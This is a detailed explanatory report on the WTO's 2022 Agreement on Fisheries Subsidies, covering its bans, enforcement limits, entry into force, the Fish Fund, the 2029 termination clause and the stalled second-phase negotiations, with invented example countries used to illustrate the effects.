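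The coastal state may also lose money if it recognises a stock as overfished. The ban then applies to subsidies for its own fleet and for any foreign fleet that pays to fish there. Some of those foreign boats may leave and stop paying access fees.

Article 4 lets a government keep subsidising the fishing of an overfished stock if it uses those subsidies "or other measures" to bring the stock back to a biologically sustainable level. MFAT reads this as requiring the subsidies themselves to serve to rebuild the stock. Pew Charitable Trusts reads it as allowing the subsidies to continue as long as the government has measures to rebuild the stock. Pew's reading fits the words "or other measures" better, but it makes the exception very broad. A government could point to a catch limit to justify a fuel refund that encourages boats to exceed that limit. The coastal state or regional body sets the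 recovery target, which has no deadline.

A stock is unlikely to be recognised as overfished if nobody has assessed it. For unassessed stocks, the Agreement requires governments only to take special care and exercise due restraint when granting subsidies, as it does for subsidies to ships under other flags. The UN Fish Stocks Agreement, a 1995 treaty on fish that migrate or cross maritime borders, is stricter because it bars governments from using a lack of scientific information as a reason to postpone conservation measures. Gervasoni (2026), in *The WTO Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies*, finds no such explicit precautionary approach in the WTO text. A government that wants to keep a subsidy may therefore be better off if the stock is never surveyed.

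### The unmanaged high seas

Article 5 bans subsidies for fishing outside every country's jurisdiction and outside the competence of any relevant regional body. The ban applies without anyone having to make a finding, and it should be possible to settle most cases with a map and a list of species. The South Centre says the ban covers a very small share of global fishing. Pew Charitable Trusts expects it to matter more for distant-water fleets, because nobody manages most squid and many other species that live 200 to 1,000 metres down.

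However, a regional body can have competence over a stock without managing it. Suppose the body's founding treaty covers squid, but its members have never agreed on any rules for catching them. The body still has competence over the squid, so the ban apparently does not apply.

Governments may pay for disaster relief if they limit it to a particular disaster, area and period, and do not rebuild a fleet beyond its earlier level. The bans on subsidies for IUU fishing and overfished stocks still apply to this relief, so the exception mainly exempts it from the high-seas ban. The exception would have been much more important if negotiators had kept the general ban on overcapacity subsidies.

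### What a WTO panel can review

If Country C keeps paying the *Grey Petrel*'s refund, Country A can bring a WTO case. The panel can decide whether the refund is a specific subsidy, whether it went to the ship or company named in A's finding, and whether C withheld it for long enough. C could reply that A's finding never triggered the ban, because A gave no notice or had no relevant facts to support it. The panel would then have to examine how A reached its finding.

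India wanted to prevent this, and argued during the negotiations that coastal states' findings should have primacy and be exempt from WTO dispute settlement. The final text contains no such exemption, but it limits what a panel can do. A panel cannot itself find that a vessel fished illegally or that a stock is overfished, and it cannot overturn A's fine. It is unclear how closely a panel could check the facts behind a finding, or check that a coastal state used the best science available to it.

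Article 11 also bars a panel from making any finding that would require it to rule on a territorial claim or a maritime boundary. If A had caught the *Grey Petrel* in waters that B also claimed, C could argue that A had no jurisdiction there, and the panel could not settle the question. Fleets that work in contested waters may therefore be able to keep subsidies they would lose elsewhere.

WTO law normally lets a government complain about a lawful measure that deprives it of benefits it expected, but the Agreement excludes such complaints. It also protects developing countries for two years from challenges under Articles 3 and 4 to subsidies for fishing within their own EEZs.

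### The remedy and its limits

A government that loses a case must withdraw the subsidy without delay. Mazzotti notes that it cannot keep paying and offset the harm instead, as it could with most other subsidies that break WTO rules. If it keeps paying anyway, the other side's retaliation must be "appropriate", and whether the threat of retaliation is effective could depend on how that word is interpreted.

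*An Environmental Agreement in a Trade Court* (Auld, Del Savio and Feris, 2024) shows that WTO arbitrators have been inconsistent in how they set the amount of retaliation. In disputes over Brazilian aircraft financing in 2000 and US tax breaks in 2002, they based it on the value of the subsidy. In 2003 they allowed retaliation worth 120% of a Canadian aircraft subsidy, because Canada had said it would not withdraw the subsidy. But in a 2009 decision on US cotton, the arbitrator held that the harm to the complaining country's trade was relevant.

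Retaliation based on the value of the subsidy, here the *Grey Petrel*'s refund, would be worth about $300,000 a year, or $360,000 with the 20% increase applied to Canada. If the arbitrator used trade losses instead, a small island state that exported no competing fish might be allowed almost no retaliation, even if the ship had badly damaged its stocks.

Auld and colleagues conclude that the Agreement is largely unenforceable in its current form, and that governments will have to rely on diplomacy and unilateral measures. They add that small countries often import too little for retaliation to hurt a larger opponent, and that only one least-developed country has ever brought a WTO case. Their conclusion seems right for a small coastal state facing a major distant-water fishing power, especially one that can block a ruling by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body. A large fish exporter that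 could show lost sales would have a better chance of enforcing the Agreement.

### Indonesia and the law of the sea

In a statement on 29 March 2026, during the WTO's ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, Indonesia argued that the Agreement may conflict with UNCLOS (Kanth 2026, *MC14*). Indonesia has jurisdiction over more than 6 million square kilometres of sea, and it arrests and sinks foreign vessels that fish there illegally. It fears that WTO rules could restrict how a coastal state manages, supports and polices fishing in its own EEZ, and that a panel could expose measures lawful under UNCLOS to legal challenge. Indonesia said it would consider going to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea if that happened.

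The Agreement already contains some protection for coastal states. Article 11 provides that nothing in the Agreement prejudices members' rights under the law of the sea, and a footnote to Article 3 adds that nothing in that article delays or invalidates a finding of illegal fishing. Indonesia could therefore arrest a trawler and prosecute its crew without following any of the WTO steps. It would lose only the power to make another government stop the trawler's subsidy. The steps also have some precedent in the law of the sea, since UNCLOS already requires a coastal state to notify the flag state promptly when it detains a ship.

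Subsidy rules may also help countries carry out UNCLOS, as Young (2017) argued in *The 'Law of the Sea' Obligations Underpinning Fisheries Subsidies Disciplines* before members adopted the Agreement. A coastal state has sovereign rights over the fish in its EEZ but must make sure that nobody over-exploits them, and flag states must take the necessary measures to stop their ships from fishing illegally. A government that subsidises illegal fishing works against duties it already has. Gervasoni compared the final text with UNCLOS and the Fish Stocks Agreement and found them complementary, but also argued that the WTO deal reinforces colonial inequalities.

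These replies deal well with Indonesia's power to police foreign ships, but less well with its subsidies to its own fishers. A regional body could list an Indonesian vessel, or recognise a stock as overfished, against the Indonesian government's wishes. If Indonesia had accepted the Agreement and belonged to that body, it would have to apply the subsidy ban. This would be a real limit on its freedom, but Indonesia would have agreed to it, and UNCLOS contains no right to subsidise fishing.

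The position would be less clear if Indonesia did not belong to the regional body. Under Article 11, members are not bound by the decisions of bodies they have not joined, "except as otherwise provided". The text does not specify whether the subsidy ban falls under this exception. Young found that 89 of the WTO's 164 members at the time had not joined the Fish Stocks Agreement, which requires its parties to respect regional conservation measures even if those parties do not belong to the body concerned.

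Indonesia's worry about panels also has some basis. If it brought a case over a foreign trawler's subsidy, the other government could challenge the evidence behind Indonesia's finding. If Indonesia lost, the trawler would keep its subsidy, but the Indonesian prosecution would remain valid.

Indonesia also complained of unfairness, arguing that coastal states pay for patrols and conservation while distant-water fleets often drive the pressure on fish. It warned against letting countries fish in others' EEZs because of "historical practices", a phrase that does not appear in the 2022 Agreement. Adam Wolfenden of the Pacific Network on Globalisation called Indonesia's legal concerns legitimate and said members should resolve them before they negotiate further limits. The complaint about distant-water fleets is a good reason to want stronger rules against their subsidies, but a weaker reason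 to stay out of the Agreement, because the Agreement would let Indonesia cut off a foreign ship's subsidy by proving that the ship had fished illegally in Indonesian waters.

In a July 2025 trade deal with the United States, Indonesia promised to "accept and fully implement" the Agreement, according to Third World Network.

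## How the 2022 Agreement entered into force, how it is funded and how it can end

Indonesia had still not kept that promise in November 2026, so the Agreement did not bind it. To be bound, each government that joined the consensus of June 2022 also had to deposit a formal instrument of acceptance with the WTO, which in many countries requires parliament's approval first. Trade β Blog points out that WTO members have never all accepted a new WTO agreement or amendment.

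### Counting to 111

The Agreement needed acceptances from two-thirds of the WTO's 166 members, which rounds up to 111. The EU deposits one instrument for its 27 member states, and the WTO counts it as 27 acceptances. The EU's own membership adds nothing to the count, so the total cannot exceed 165. This table shows the totals up to September 2025, based on dates in the Dutch Treaty Database.

| Date | Total acceptances | Some of the members that joined in the period |
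|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 55 | Switzerland (the first), United States, EU, China, Japan, South Korea |
| End of 2024 | 88 | Norway, Russia, Malaysia, Philippines, South Africa |
| 15 September 2025 | 112 | Argentina, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, Brazil, Viet Nam |
| 26 March 2026 | 119 | Oman, Mauritania, Paraguay, Samoa |
| 20 July 2026 | 123 | India |

The biggest subsidisers (China, the EU, the United States, South Korea and Japan) had all accepted the Agreement by 23 October 2023, 16 months after ministers adopted it, which suggests that it required little of them. Collecting enough acceptances from other governments took almost two more years. Ceremonies seem to have helped, since eight governments deposited their instruments on 26 February 2024, the day a ministerial conference opened in Abu Dhabi.

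Nepal's acceptance brought the total to 108 in August 2025, according to Marine Technology News. On 15 September, Brazil, Kenya, Tonga and Viet Nam handed in their instruments of acceptance at a meeting in Geneva, as the WTO announced that day. The Agreement entered into force at once, just under 39 months after its adoption.

Every member counts equally toward the threshold, regardless of how much it fishes, so Nepal's acceptance counted as much as China's. Of the 112 acceptances, 18 came from landlocked countries, including Nepal, Chad and five EU states.

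### India joins and Indonesia stays out

Some large fishing countries had still not joined the Agreement. In Mongabay's *Talks to reduce funding for overfishing remain stalled at WTO meeting* (2026), the trade policy scholar Kristen Hopewell named Indonesia, India, Mexico, Morocco and Thailand among the holdouts, and said that together they took over 25% of the world's marine catch.

India had refused to join, arguing that the polluter should pay. It wanted heavier obligations for members with a history of huge subsidies and large-scale fishing, according to Mondaq's *TPM Newsletter October 2025 Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies an overview* (2025). India accepted the Agreement on 20 July 2026 without getting those heavier obligations.

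Outlook Business' *India joins WTO fisheries subsidies pact, becomes 123rd member to ratify* gives several reasons why India joined. Foreign buyers increasingly want proof that seafood is sustainable, and joining should help Indian exporters reassure them. Farmed shrimp, India's main seafood export, falls outside the agreement's rules. India had also issued its own rules in 2025 for fishing in its exclusive economic zone (EEZ) and guidelines for its vessels on the high seas.

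India also gave up little in the second-phase talks by accepting the Agreement. Governance Now's *Distinguishing Fish 1 and Fish 2* (2026), a column by two Indian researchers, argues that acceptance silenced critics who called India an obstructionist and left its demand for a 25-year transition intact. IANS's *India's WTO fisheries ratification a pragmatic step* (2026) reports that India's fisheries ministry circulated a similar argument in October, stressing that the Agreement does not cover overcapacity subsidies, such as those for fuel, ice and new boats.

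India gave up little by accepting the Agreement, but it is still somewhat constrained. If Sri Lanka, which has also accepted, finds that an Indian trawler fished illegally in Sri Lankan waters, India must stop subsidising the trawler.

In November 2026, 42 members with almost 20% of the world's sea catch remained outside the 2022 Agreement, according to Trade β Blog's *Chair calls for WTO fish subsidy talks to be more concrete, detailed* (2026). The most important is Indonesia, the second-largest fishing nation. In March, the Indonesian news agency Antara reported an argument that subsidies in developing countries are a social safety net that protects against poverty, not a means of expanding fleets. This argument works better against a general ban on overcapacity subsidies than against the 2022 Agreement, which lets a government support poor fishers unless they fish illegally or fish an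 overfished stock that nobody is trying to rebuild.

### The grace period for developing members

Developing members are protected for two years, until 14 September 2027, from WTO cases over subsidies for fishing in their own EEZs. They must still report and have laws in place that prevent subsidies for illegal fishing.

The two-year grace period runs from the Agreement's entry into force, so members that join late get less of it. India had less than 14 months left when it accepted, and a country that joins in October 2027 will get none. The prospect of losing time gives governments little reason to hurry, because a government that stays out has no obligations at all, which is better for it than any grace period.

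The South Centre doubts that a short delay will help countries that lack the staff and equipment to monitor their fisheries. These countries also need money and expertise, and the Agreement offers some of both through a voluntary fund.

### The Fish Fund

Article 7 provides for the Fisheries Funding Mechanism, known as the Fish Fund. The WTO runs it with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, the International Fund for Agricultural Development and the World Bank Group. The fund depends on voluntary contributions from members and cannot draw on the WTO's regular budget.

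By April 2026, 18 members had pledged 15.7 million Swiss francs (about $20 million) to the Fish Fund, according to ABS News Service's *WTO Opens Second Call for Fish Fund Grants* (2026). Spain and Germany had promised €2 million each, and landlocked Liechtenstein 40,000 francs. Neither China nor the United States appeared in the South Centre's list of donors in June 2025. Pledged money may take years to arrive. Germany, for example, promised its €2 million over several years and started with €500,000.

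Only developing and least-developed members that have accepted the Agreement may apply to the Fund, so it gives them a reason to join. Governments respond to calls for proposals, and a steering committee chooses which projects to support. The Fund offers preparation grants of up to $50,000 and grants for carrying out projects.

The committee approved 26 grants worth about $3 million in November 2025, the WTO told the UN. By late October 2026, the total had reached 43 grants worth about $5.1 million, benefiting 41 members, according to the WTO's account of that month's fisheries committee meeting. The average grant is about $119,000, which might pay for legal drafting, training or a database of vessels but is unlikely to cover a patrol fleet.

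The South Centre calls the pledges modest next to the world's fisheries subsidies. They are less than 0.1% of the $22.2 billion in capacity-enhancing subsidies, but the Fund exists to help governments comply with the Agreement, not to replace what fishers lose. For now, its slow spending looks like a bigger problem than its size. A year after it started work, it had awarded only about a quarter of the money promised. It aims to hold at least two calls for proposals each year, but it opened one in February 2026 and expects the next in 2027.

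*Promoting sustainable fishing* (Zhao, 2025) identifies problems that could slow it further, including difficult applications and vague criteria for choosing between projects. Zhao also criticises the unpredictable financing and weak monitoring of results. Simpler forms and published priorities would be fairly easy to provide. Predictable financing is harder, because donors can stop giving at any time and the Agreement may not last beyond 2029.

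### What happens on 15 September 2029

Under Article 12, the Agreement ends on 15 September 2029, four years after it entered into force, unless members have adopted "comprehensive disciplines" by then or the General Council decides otherwise.

Members have to adopt the new rules by then, but they do not need to collect another 111 acceptances. The Agreement does not define "comprehensive", but the word presumably means that the rules must include a general ban on overcapacity subsidies. The negotiating mandate called for "comprehensive and effective" rules, but Article 12 leaves out "effective". The South Centre suggests that a broad but weak deal might therefore be enough to save the Agreement.

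If the Agreement lapsed, governments could lawfully resume many of the payments it had stopped. For example, if Country A caught the *Grey Petrel*, the subsidised trawler in the earlier example, in June 2029 and banned it from its waters for 18 months, Country C would have to stop the ship's fuel refund, but only for about three months, until the Agreement lapsed. Country A's ban would continue. The Fish Fund and the fisheries committee would lose their legal basis.

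### Is the clause without precedent?

The Agreement on Textiles and Clothing, a multilateral WTO agreement that phased out import quotas on clothes and fabrics, ended automatically on 1 January 2005, and its text ruled out any extension. The South Centre is therefore wrong to call the 2022 Agreement's termination clause unprecedented and to claim that no other multilateral WTO agreement on goods ends automatically.

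Article 31 of the SCM Agreement is a closer parallel. It gave three provisions of the general subsidy rules a life of five years from January 1995, unless the subsidies committee extended them:

- Article 6.1 presumed that certain subsidies caused serious harm to other members, including those worth more than 5% of a product's value. The paying government had to prove otherwise.
- Article 8 protected some subsidies from challenge. They included certain support for research and poor regions, and one-off payments of up to 20% of the cost of adapting existing plants to new environmental requirements.
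- Article 9 let a member seek a remedy if a protected subsidy nevertheless did serious damage to one of its industries.

The committee did not agree on an extension, and all three provisions lapsed at the end of 1999. WTO law lost its presumption against large subsidies and its protection for some environmental subsidies, and members have restored neither in the 26 years since.

The termination clause goes further than Article 31 because it ends a whole agreement. It also differs from the textiles deadline because the Agreement's survival depends on the success of another negotiation, a link that appears to be new. But the 1999 lapse shows that members can lose WTO rules simply by failing to agree to renew them, and that the rules are hard to get back.

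### Whom the deadline helps

Members normally keep their existing rules when WTO talks fail, but under the termination clause they lose some of them, which weakens the members that value those rules most.

Suppose a small coastal state values the 2022 Agreement at 10 points because it helps keep poachers away. A large fishing country that never accepted the Agreement values it at zero. The large country will accept a second deal only if it contains many exemptions. The coastal state rates that deal at minus 4, which is worse than no second deal, perhaps because it would legitimise the subsidies of foreign fleets.

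| Coastal state's choice | Without the termination clause | With the termination clause |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the weak deal | 10 | 0 |
| Accept the weak deal | 6 | 6 |

The coastal state rejects the deal without the clause but accepts it with the clause, although the large country has offered it nothing more. The same reasoning applies to a member that has accepted the Agreement but would not much mind losing it. India and the United States have accepted it, and Mongabay reports that they and Indonesia oppose the current second-phase draft.

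The South Centre nevertheless wants to keep the clause. It argues that without a deadline, an incomplete agreement that leaves most harmful subsidies alone could become permanent. It also thinks members should be able to judge the Agreement and the Fund by their results before committing for good.

The concern about permanence is reasonable, since governments content with the narrow bans would otherwise have little reason to keep negotiating. But the threat of termination puts pressure only on governments that want to keep the Agreement. The largest subsidisers would lose little, and a lapse would free them from the few limits they have accepted. The timing also weakens the South Centre's argument. Developing members' grace period ends only two years before the deadline, and the first full review of the Agreement is not due until September 2030, a year after it may have ended.

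### Ways to save the Agreement

The General Council could decide to keep the Agreement in force. All WTO members sit on the Council, including the 42 that have not accepted the Agreement, and any of them could block a consensus. Indonesia could therefore help to end a treaty that has never bound it, or ask for concessions in return for letting the treaty continue.

Legally, the supporters could overcome this by calling a vote, since the members that have accepted the Agreement have far more votes than the simple majority required. But they would have to abandon the practice of deciding by consensus, which many of them value because it protects them.

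At the General Council in July 2025, one member proposed separating the Agreement's survival from the second-phase talks. According to the South Centre, many others thought this could wait until the next ministerial conference, expected in 2028, or later. Removing the clause that links the two would require a treaty amendment, which would need another 111 acceptances. The last round of acceptances took 39 months, and in December 2026 only 33 months remained before the deadline.

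An extension by the General Council would be quicker. Article 12 sets no limit on what the Council may decide, so it could apparently keep the Agreement for two more years or indefinitely. A member might hesitate to object openly to keeping rules against illegal fishing. But a short extension would soon need another consensus, and without one the Agreement could lapse, as the moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions has.

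## The unfinished talks on overcapacity and overfishing

Members could also save the 2022 Agreement by completing the second-phase talks, which are meant to add the general ban that ministers dropped in 2022. They have had a nearly finished text since 2024, and the chair of the talks, Ambassador Einar Gunnarsson of Iceland, issued the latest version on 29 November that year. The draft would ban subsidies that contribute to overcapacity or overfishing, but let governments keep many of them on certain conditions. Under its Article E.1, the new rules and the 2022 Agreement together would count as the "comprehensive disciplines" that prevent termination in 2029.

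### The ban and the sustainability test

Kanth (2024), in *WTO*, quotes most of the November draft. It lists eight kinds of subsidy that governments would have to treat as harmful:

- building, buying, maintaining or modernising boats
- machines and equipment, such as engines and fish-finders
- fuel, ice and bait
- crew costs, social charges and insurance
- income support, except during seasonal closures
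- price support for the catch
- support at sea
- cover for operating losses

A government that challenged a listed subsidy would not have to prove that it damaged a fish stock. Irschlinger (2024), in *World Trade Organization Talks on Subsidies That Contribute to Overcapacity and Overfishing*, points out that the list is not exhaustive, so a panel could also rule against other subsidies if there were evidence of harm. But the ban would cover only specific subsidies, as the 2022 Agreement does. An April 2024 draft included a request that governments report non-specific fuel subsidies where possible, but the November draft dropped it.

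A government could keep any subsidy on the list if it "demonstrates that measures are implemented to maintain" the stock at a biologically sustainable level. It would have to report its conservation measures, the state of the stocks, the catch and the size of the fleet, and answer other members' questions in writing. Some members wanted to allow subsidies only where fisheries management had proved effective. Others replied that effectiveness is hard to prove even with a well-developed system, and the draft reflects this second view. A country with credible measures in place could therefore pass the test while its stock kept shrinking.

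The test is somewhat stricter for developed members, and for developing members that are among the ten largest subsidisers or fish a lot in distant waters. Within six months of starting a new subsidy programme, they would have to explain why their measures "can reasonably be expected" to keep stocks sustainable. Other developing members could wait for their regular subsidy reports, due every two years, and would not need to include the explanation. The South Centre reports that members disagreed about how much distant-water fishing should put a country in the stricter group, with some proposing 2% of the world's catch and others 4%. The November draft uses the word "significantly" instead of a figure.

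Tipping and Irschlinger (2026), in *Examining Key Steps in “Fish 2” negotiations*, trace how the terms changed between drafts.

| | June 2022 | December 2023 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who faces the stricter test | Nobody (one test for all) | The 20 largest subsidisers | Developed members, the 10 largest subsidisers and major distant-water fleets |
| Deadline under the stricter test | None | 3 months | 6 months |
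| Subsidies tied to distant-water fishing | Banned, except some support for access fees | Banned, with a possible exception | Discouraged, and banned unless they pass the stricter test |
| Transition for developing members | 7 years, or until 2030 | Undecided | 10 years |
| Exemption for poor, small-scale fishers | Within 12 or 24 nautical miles of shore | Within 12 or 24 nautical miles of shore | At any distance, but not for "industrialized" fishing |

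Many members had wanted an unconditional ban on subsidies tied to distant-water fishing. They argued that a government has little control over how other countries manage the waters where its fleet fishes, and that those countries suffer most if the fleet overfishes. Governments with distant-water fleets replied that these subsidies do no more harm than other subsidies if someone manages the fishery. Under the compromise, members are to refrain from paying them "to the greatest extent possible", which a panel could hardly enforce. But a government that pays anyway must pass the stricter test, which could be difficult if its fleet fishes off a country that has never assessed its fish stocks.

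### Who would be exempt

The ban would not apply to least-developed members, or to any developing member that takes no more than 0.8% of the world's marine catch. A developing member would lose this exemption only after exceeding that share for three years in a row. Other developing members could permanently subsidise small-scale fishing that is "primarily low income, resource poor or livelihood in nature", and each government would write its own definition.

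Developing countries could also subsidise larger boats in their own waters, and in fisheries under a regional body, for a transition period. The July 2024 draft set this period at ten years. Tipping and Irschlinger give the same figure for the November text, but Kanth quotes that text with the number left blank. Other members could not bring a case for two years after the transition, and a government could ask for two extensions of two years each. With a ten-year transition and both extensions, a developing country could go 16 years without facing a legal challenge.

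Irschlinger estimates how much the permanent exemptions would cover. Least-developed members account for 1.7% of the relevant subsidies and 7% of the world's catch. Other developing members below the 0.8% threshold account for 5% of the subsidies and 9% of the catch, and the small-scale fleets of developing members account for 5% of the subsidies and 18% of the catch. The last two groups overlap, so the exemptions would cover at most 12% of the subsidies but perhaps a third of the catch.

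The temporary exemption could cover much more, since developing members pay 60% of the relevant subsidies. But that figure includes China, South Korea and Taiwan, and the draft encourages developing members that pay subsidies to give up their exemptions. If China gave up its exemptions, the transition period would matter much less.

### Two countries under the draft

Arvik and Maruna are invented WTO members. Arvik is rich and manages its fisheries well. Maruna is a mid-sized developing country that has assessed few of its fish stocks. Both fleets fish only in their own waters.

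| | Arvik | Maruna |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's catch | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Yearly subsidies | $1 billion | $60 million |
| Number of fishers | 20,000 | 400,000 |
| Average subsidy per fisher | $50,000 | $150 |
| Stocks with a scientific assessment | 55 out of 60 | 5 out of 40 |

Arvik spends $400 million of its subsidies on fuel. Its scientists already survey the fish, and its fisheries ministry sets catch limits. To keep the fuel subsidy for boats that fish the 55 assessed stocks, officials mostly have to compile existing documents and explain why the limits should work. Arvik might have to survey the other five stocks or stop subsidising boats that fish them. If its measures remain credible, it could double its fuel subsidy, because the draft sets no cap.

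Maruna catches too much to qualify for the 0.8% exemption. It gives $20 million a year to villagers with canoes and small motorboats, and it can keep doing this permanently if it reports the payments. The other $40 million pays for fuel and engines for 2,000 trawlers. This support is exempt for ten years, and nobody can challenge it for up to six years after that. Maruna must then show that it has measures to maintain the stocks its trawlers fish. If surveys, catch limits and patrols cost $30 million a year, keeping the $40 million subsidy will cost the government $70 million a year. If Maruna can't afford that, it must stop subsidising the trawlers, while Arvik continues to spend $400 million on fuel.

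Mukesh Bhatnagar of India's Centre for WTO Studies told Mongabay that rich countries would find it much easier to demonstrate sustainability because they have already invested in managing their fisheries. A paper he co-wrote argues that the test would allow "business as usual" for the traditional big subsidisers. He is right that they would keep their subsidies. But a fuel subsidy does less damage where the government enforces a catch limit, so Maruna's $40 million may harm fish stocks more than Arvik's $400 million. Maruna's canoe fishers could suffer too, because the trawlers fish the same waters.

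The test is weaker where Arvik's catch limits are too generous, because Arvik could still pass by arguing that the limits seemed reasonable, and other members would find it hard to prove otherwise. A cap on the largest subsidisers, or a requirement that stocks stay healthy, would deal with this better than a longer exemption for Maruna's trawlers.

### What ending the subsidies could do for fish

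Christopher Costello and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara, used a bioeconomic model, which links fishing profits to the amount of fish left in the sea. They estimated in 2021 that ending all harmful fishing subsidies would increase the total weight of fish in the sea by 12.5% by 2050. The November draft would probably achieve less, because it would let many of those subsidies continue.

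The simple fishery described earlier, with 280 subsidised boats and a stock of 30,000 tonnes, shows why the gains take time. Without the $40,000 subsidy, the fishery can support only 200 boats. If the other 80 leave at once, the yearly catch falls from 8,400 tonnes to 6,000, because the remaining boats catch 20% of the stock each year. The catch grows as the stock recovers, but takes about six years to return to 8,400 tonnes. The stock reaches 45,000 tonnes after about nine years and eventually settles at 50,000, with a yearly catch of 10,000. A government that ended the subsidy would probably face at least one election before the fishers saw any benefit.

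This example leaves out enforced catch limits, which would make the gains smaller. Any global estimate therefore depends heavily on how well governments manage their fisheries. But because the draft bans subsidies where management is missing, it could do more for fish than one would expect from the amount of money it stops. That depends on whether governments assess their own management honestly, and Irschlinger thinks the effect can't be predicted precisely until they apply the rules.

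### Three near misses in 2024

After the partial deal of 2022, members spent eight weeks of meetings in 2023 reconsidering the options and returned to roughly the same design. They hoped to finish at the ministerial conference in Abu Dhabi in February 2024.

At the talks, Pacific island members asked for commitments to freeze and reduce subsidies. They got a promise to review the rules within five years. If subsidies had risen by then, the review would have to propose caps or cuts, unless members found other changes more appropriate. In the early hours of 1 March, the minister-level facilitator circulated a revised text, and a group of members working on the remaining disagreements suggested an eight-year transition for developing countries. Irschlinger writes that members came extremely close to consensus, but they left without a deal. The Pacific Network on Globalisation, a campaign group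 that had criticised the 2022 deal, urged governments to avoid a bad deal, according to PINA's *WTO fish talks collapse, Avoid a bad deal* (2024).

Gunnarsson tried again at the General Council meetings of July and December. According to Kanth (2025), he later told members that he had thought they were in "striking distance" of a deal all three times. His July draft gave developing countries ten years instead of the eight suggested in Abu Dhabi. It also excluded only "industrialized" boats from the small-scale exemption, whereas the earlier text had excluded "significantly commercial" fishing. He also weakened the review that the Pacific islands had won. By November, the draft no longer required the review to propose caps or cuts if subsidies rose, although the WTO's fisheries committee could still recommend them.

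India opposed the text throughout and submitted three papers against it in 2024. Longer exemptions could not fully satisfy India because it also objected to the sustainability test, which most other members had accepted as the basis of the deal.

After small-group meetings in May 2025, the gaps appeared to have widened. The United States, which had been ready to join a deal in Abu Dhabi under President Biden, now wanted major revisions. On 14 July, Gunnarsson told members that he saw no grounds for a deal that month. He said they could either pause and concentrate on the 2022 Agreement, or appoint a new chair and continue with the same basic design. He stepped down that summer. In September, the United States refused to negotiate on the basis of his draft and called on members to "pause" and "reflect", according to Spiegelman (2025), in *Calling for a different approach on ‘Fish 2,’ U.S.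 rules out deal*.

### Why three large members object

Kristen Hopewell, a trade policy scholar, told Mongabay that the United States, India and Indonesia were blocking a deal that the vast majority of members supported. The opposition extends a little beyond those three countries. In his July 2025 note, Gunnarsson wrote that several other members agreed with parts of the objections, though many of them still saw his draft as the best way to reach a deal.

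India still wants countries with a history of large subsidies to make the deepest cuts, and developing countries to have 25 years to adjust, compared with the maximum of 16 in the example above. It also wants exemptions to depend on how much a country spends per fisher. In its 2024 proposal, India put its own spending at $35 per fisher a year and that of some developed countries at up to $79,000.

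By that measure, Maruna's subsidies would look harmless at $150 per fisher, even though two-thirds of the money goes to 2,000 trawlers, which get $20,000 each. India would have a stronger case if it applied the measure separately to small boats and industrial fleets.

Indonesia says it fears for its small-scale fishers and considers the draft incompatible with the law of the sea. Arie Prabawa, an Indonesian fisheries consultant, told SeafoodSource that small-scale fisheries produce about 80% of the country's catch, and that fuel subsidies account for 60% to 70% of fishers' operating costs. If those figures are right, suddenly losing the subsidy would be devastating. But the draft would let Indonesia define small-scale fishing itself and subsidise it permanently, so the ban should mainly affect its larger boats. In a policy brief, Hollie Booth, a researcher at Oxford and Bangor universities,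 and Indonesian colleagues suggest keeping the existing budget but replacing free gillnets and unlimited cheap fuel with more selective gear, payments to retire boats, and rewards for sustainable fishing.

The United States has not publicly specified its objections to the draft. Saving Seafood (2025) reports that the US turned against the two-tier system, and SeafoodSource reports that it now opposes any special treatment for developing countries. Unnamed participants quoted in *WTO* (Kanth, 2025) say its main objection is that the rules are too weak, especially for distant-water fleets, with China and the EU in mind. These objections conflict with India's, so a longer transition might bring India closer to a deal but push the United States further away.

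The United States may also have lost interest in any deal that needs the agreement of all 166 members. In May 2026, after ministers had failed to renew the moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions, its ambassador, Joseph Barloon, told the General Council that any future WTO negotiations would be plurilateral. His statement, *WTO General Council Meeting* (Barloon 2026), did not mention fisheries. One difficulty with a plurilateral fisheries deal is that fleets from countries that stayed out could catch the fish that participants' fleets left behind.

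### Who wants a deal, and what it would cost them

China, the largest subsidiser, supports the draft. Xuefei Shi, a researcher affiliated with the Chr. Michelsen Institute in Norway, told SeafoodSource that China already wants to shrink its domestic fleet and can use an international agreement to help justify this at home. Meanwhile, China is adding newer and more capable distant-water vessels. Shi expects it could meet plausible demands for subsidy cuts by reducing support for domestic boats while keeping its distant-water fleet.

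In Abu Dhabi, China was ready to give up its special treatment as a developing country under this agreement, according to a source quoted by Dialogue Earth, an environmental news outlet. It has since promised more generally to stop seeking such treatment, which the UK government welcomed in *WTO General Council October 2025* (2025). This weakens the American complaint about special treatment, at least where China is concerned, but leaves the complaint about distant-water fishing largely intact.

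The EU would also keep considerable freedom under the draft. Large subsidisers argue that a general ban is workable only if they can keep supporting fisheries they manage, which the sustainability test would allow. Kanth's sources see the softer rule on distant-water fishing as a concession to the EU as well as China. Still, the EU has treated the talks as less urgent than reforming the WTO. The EEAS's *EU Statement at the Trade Negotiations Committee (TNC/HODs), 30 September 2025* (2025) called WTO reform the top priority for the next ministerial conference and suggested that reform could then help negotiations on particular subjects.

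Many African and Pacific governments would give up little under the draft, because their countries are least-developed or catch less than 0.8% of the world's fish. Kanth says the 0.8% exemption mainly benefits the African, Caribbean and Pacific group. Their fishers compete with heavily subsidised foreign fleets, and Hopewell says reining in those subsidies is a major priority for many developing countries. These governments mainly care whether the rules would be strict enough on others, which is why Pacific islands pushed for reductions in Abu Dhabi. The weaker review clause is a loss for them.

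Shi thinks a complete failure would strengthen the distant-water powers and leave small-scale fishers in India and Indonesia among the biggest losers. That seems plausible for fishers whose waters attract foreign boats, but less certain for those who compete mainly with their own country's trawlers, which India and Indonesia could limit without a treaty.

### Starting again

At the Yaoundé conference in March 2026, ministers agreed to continue negotiating and to aim for recommendations by the next conference, expected in 2028. Hopewell called this "kicking the can down the road". After a year without talks, the new chair, Ambassador Leslie Ramsammy of Guyana, planned three "Fish Weeks" for autumn 2026 so that members could exchange ideas before negotiations resume in 2027.

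The first Fish Week began in late September. The second ran from 2 to 6 November, and officials came from capitals for it. Ramsammy took their attendance as a sign that governments still want a deal. Sri Lanka and Norway organised a session on how the proposed rules would work in practice. Trade β Blog reports that members probably did not change their positions, and that Ramsammy urged them to be more concrete. Some members wanted more time before the third week, due before the end of the year.

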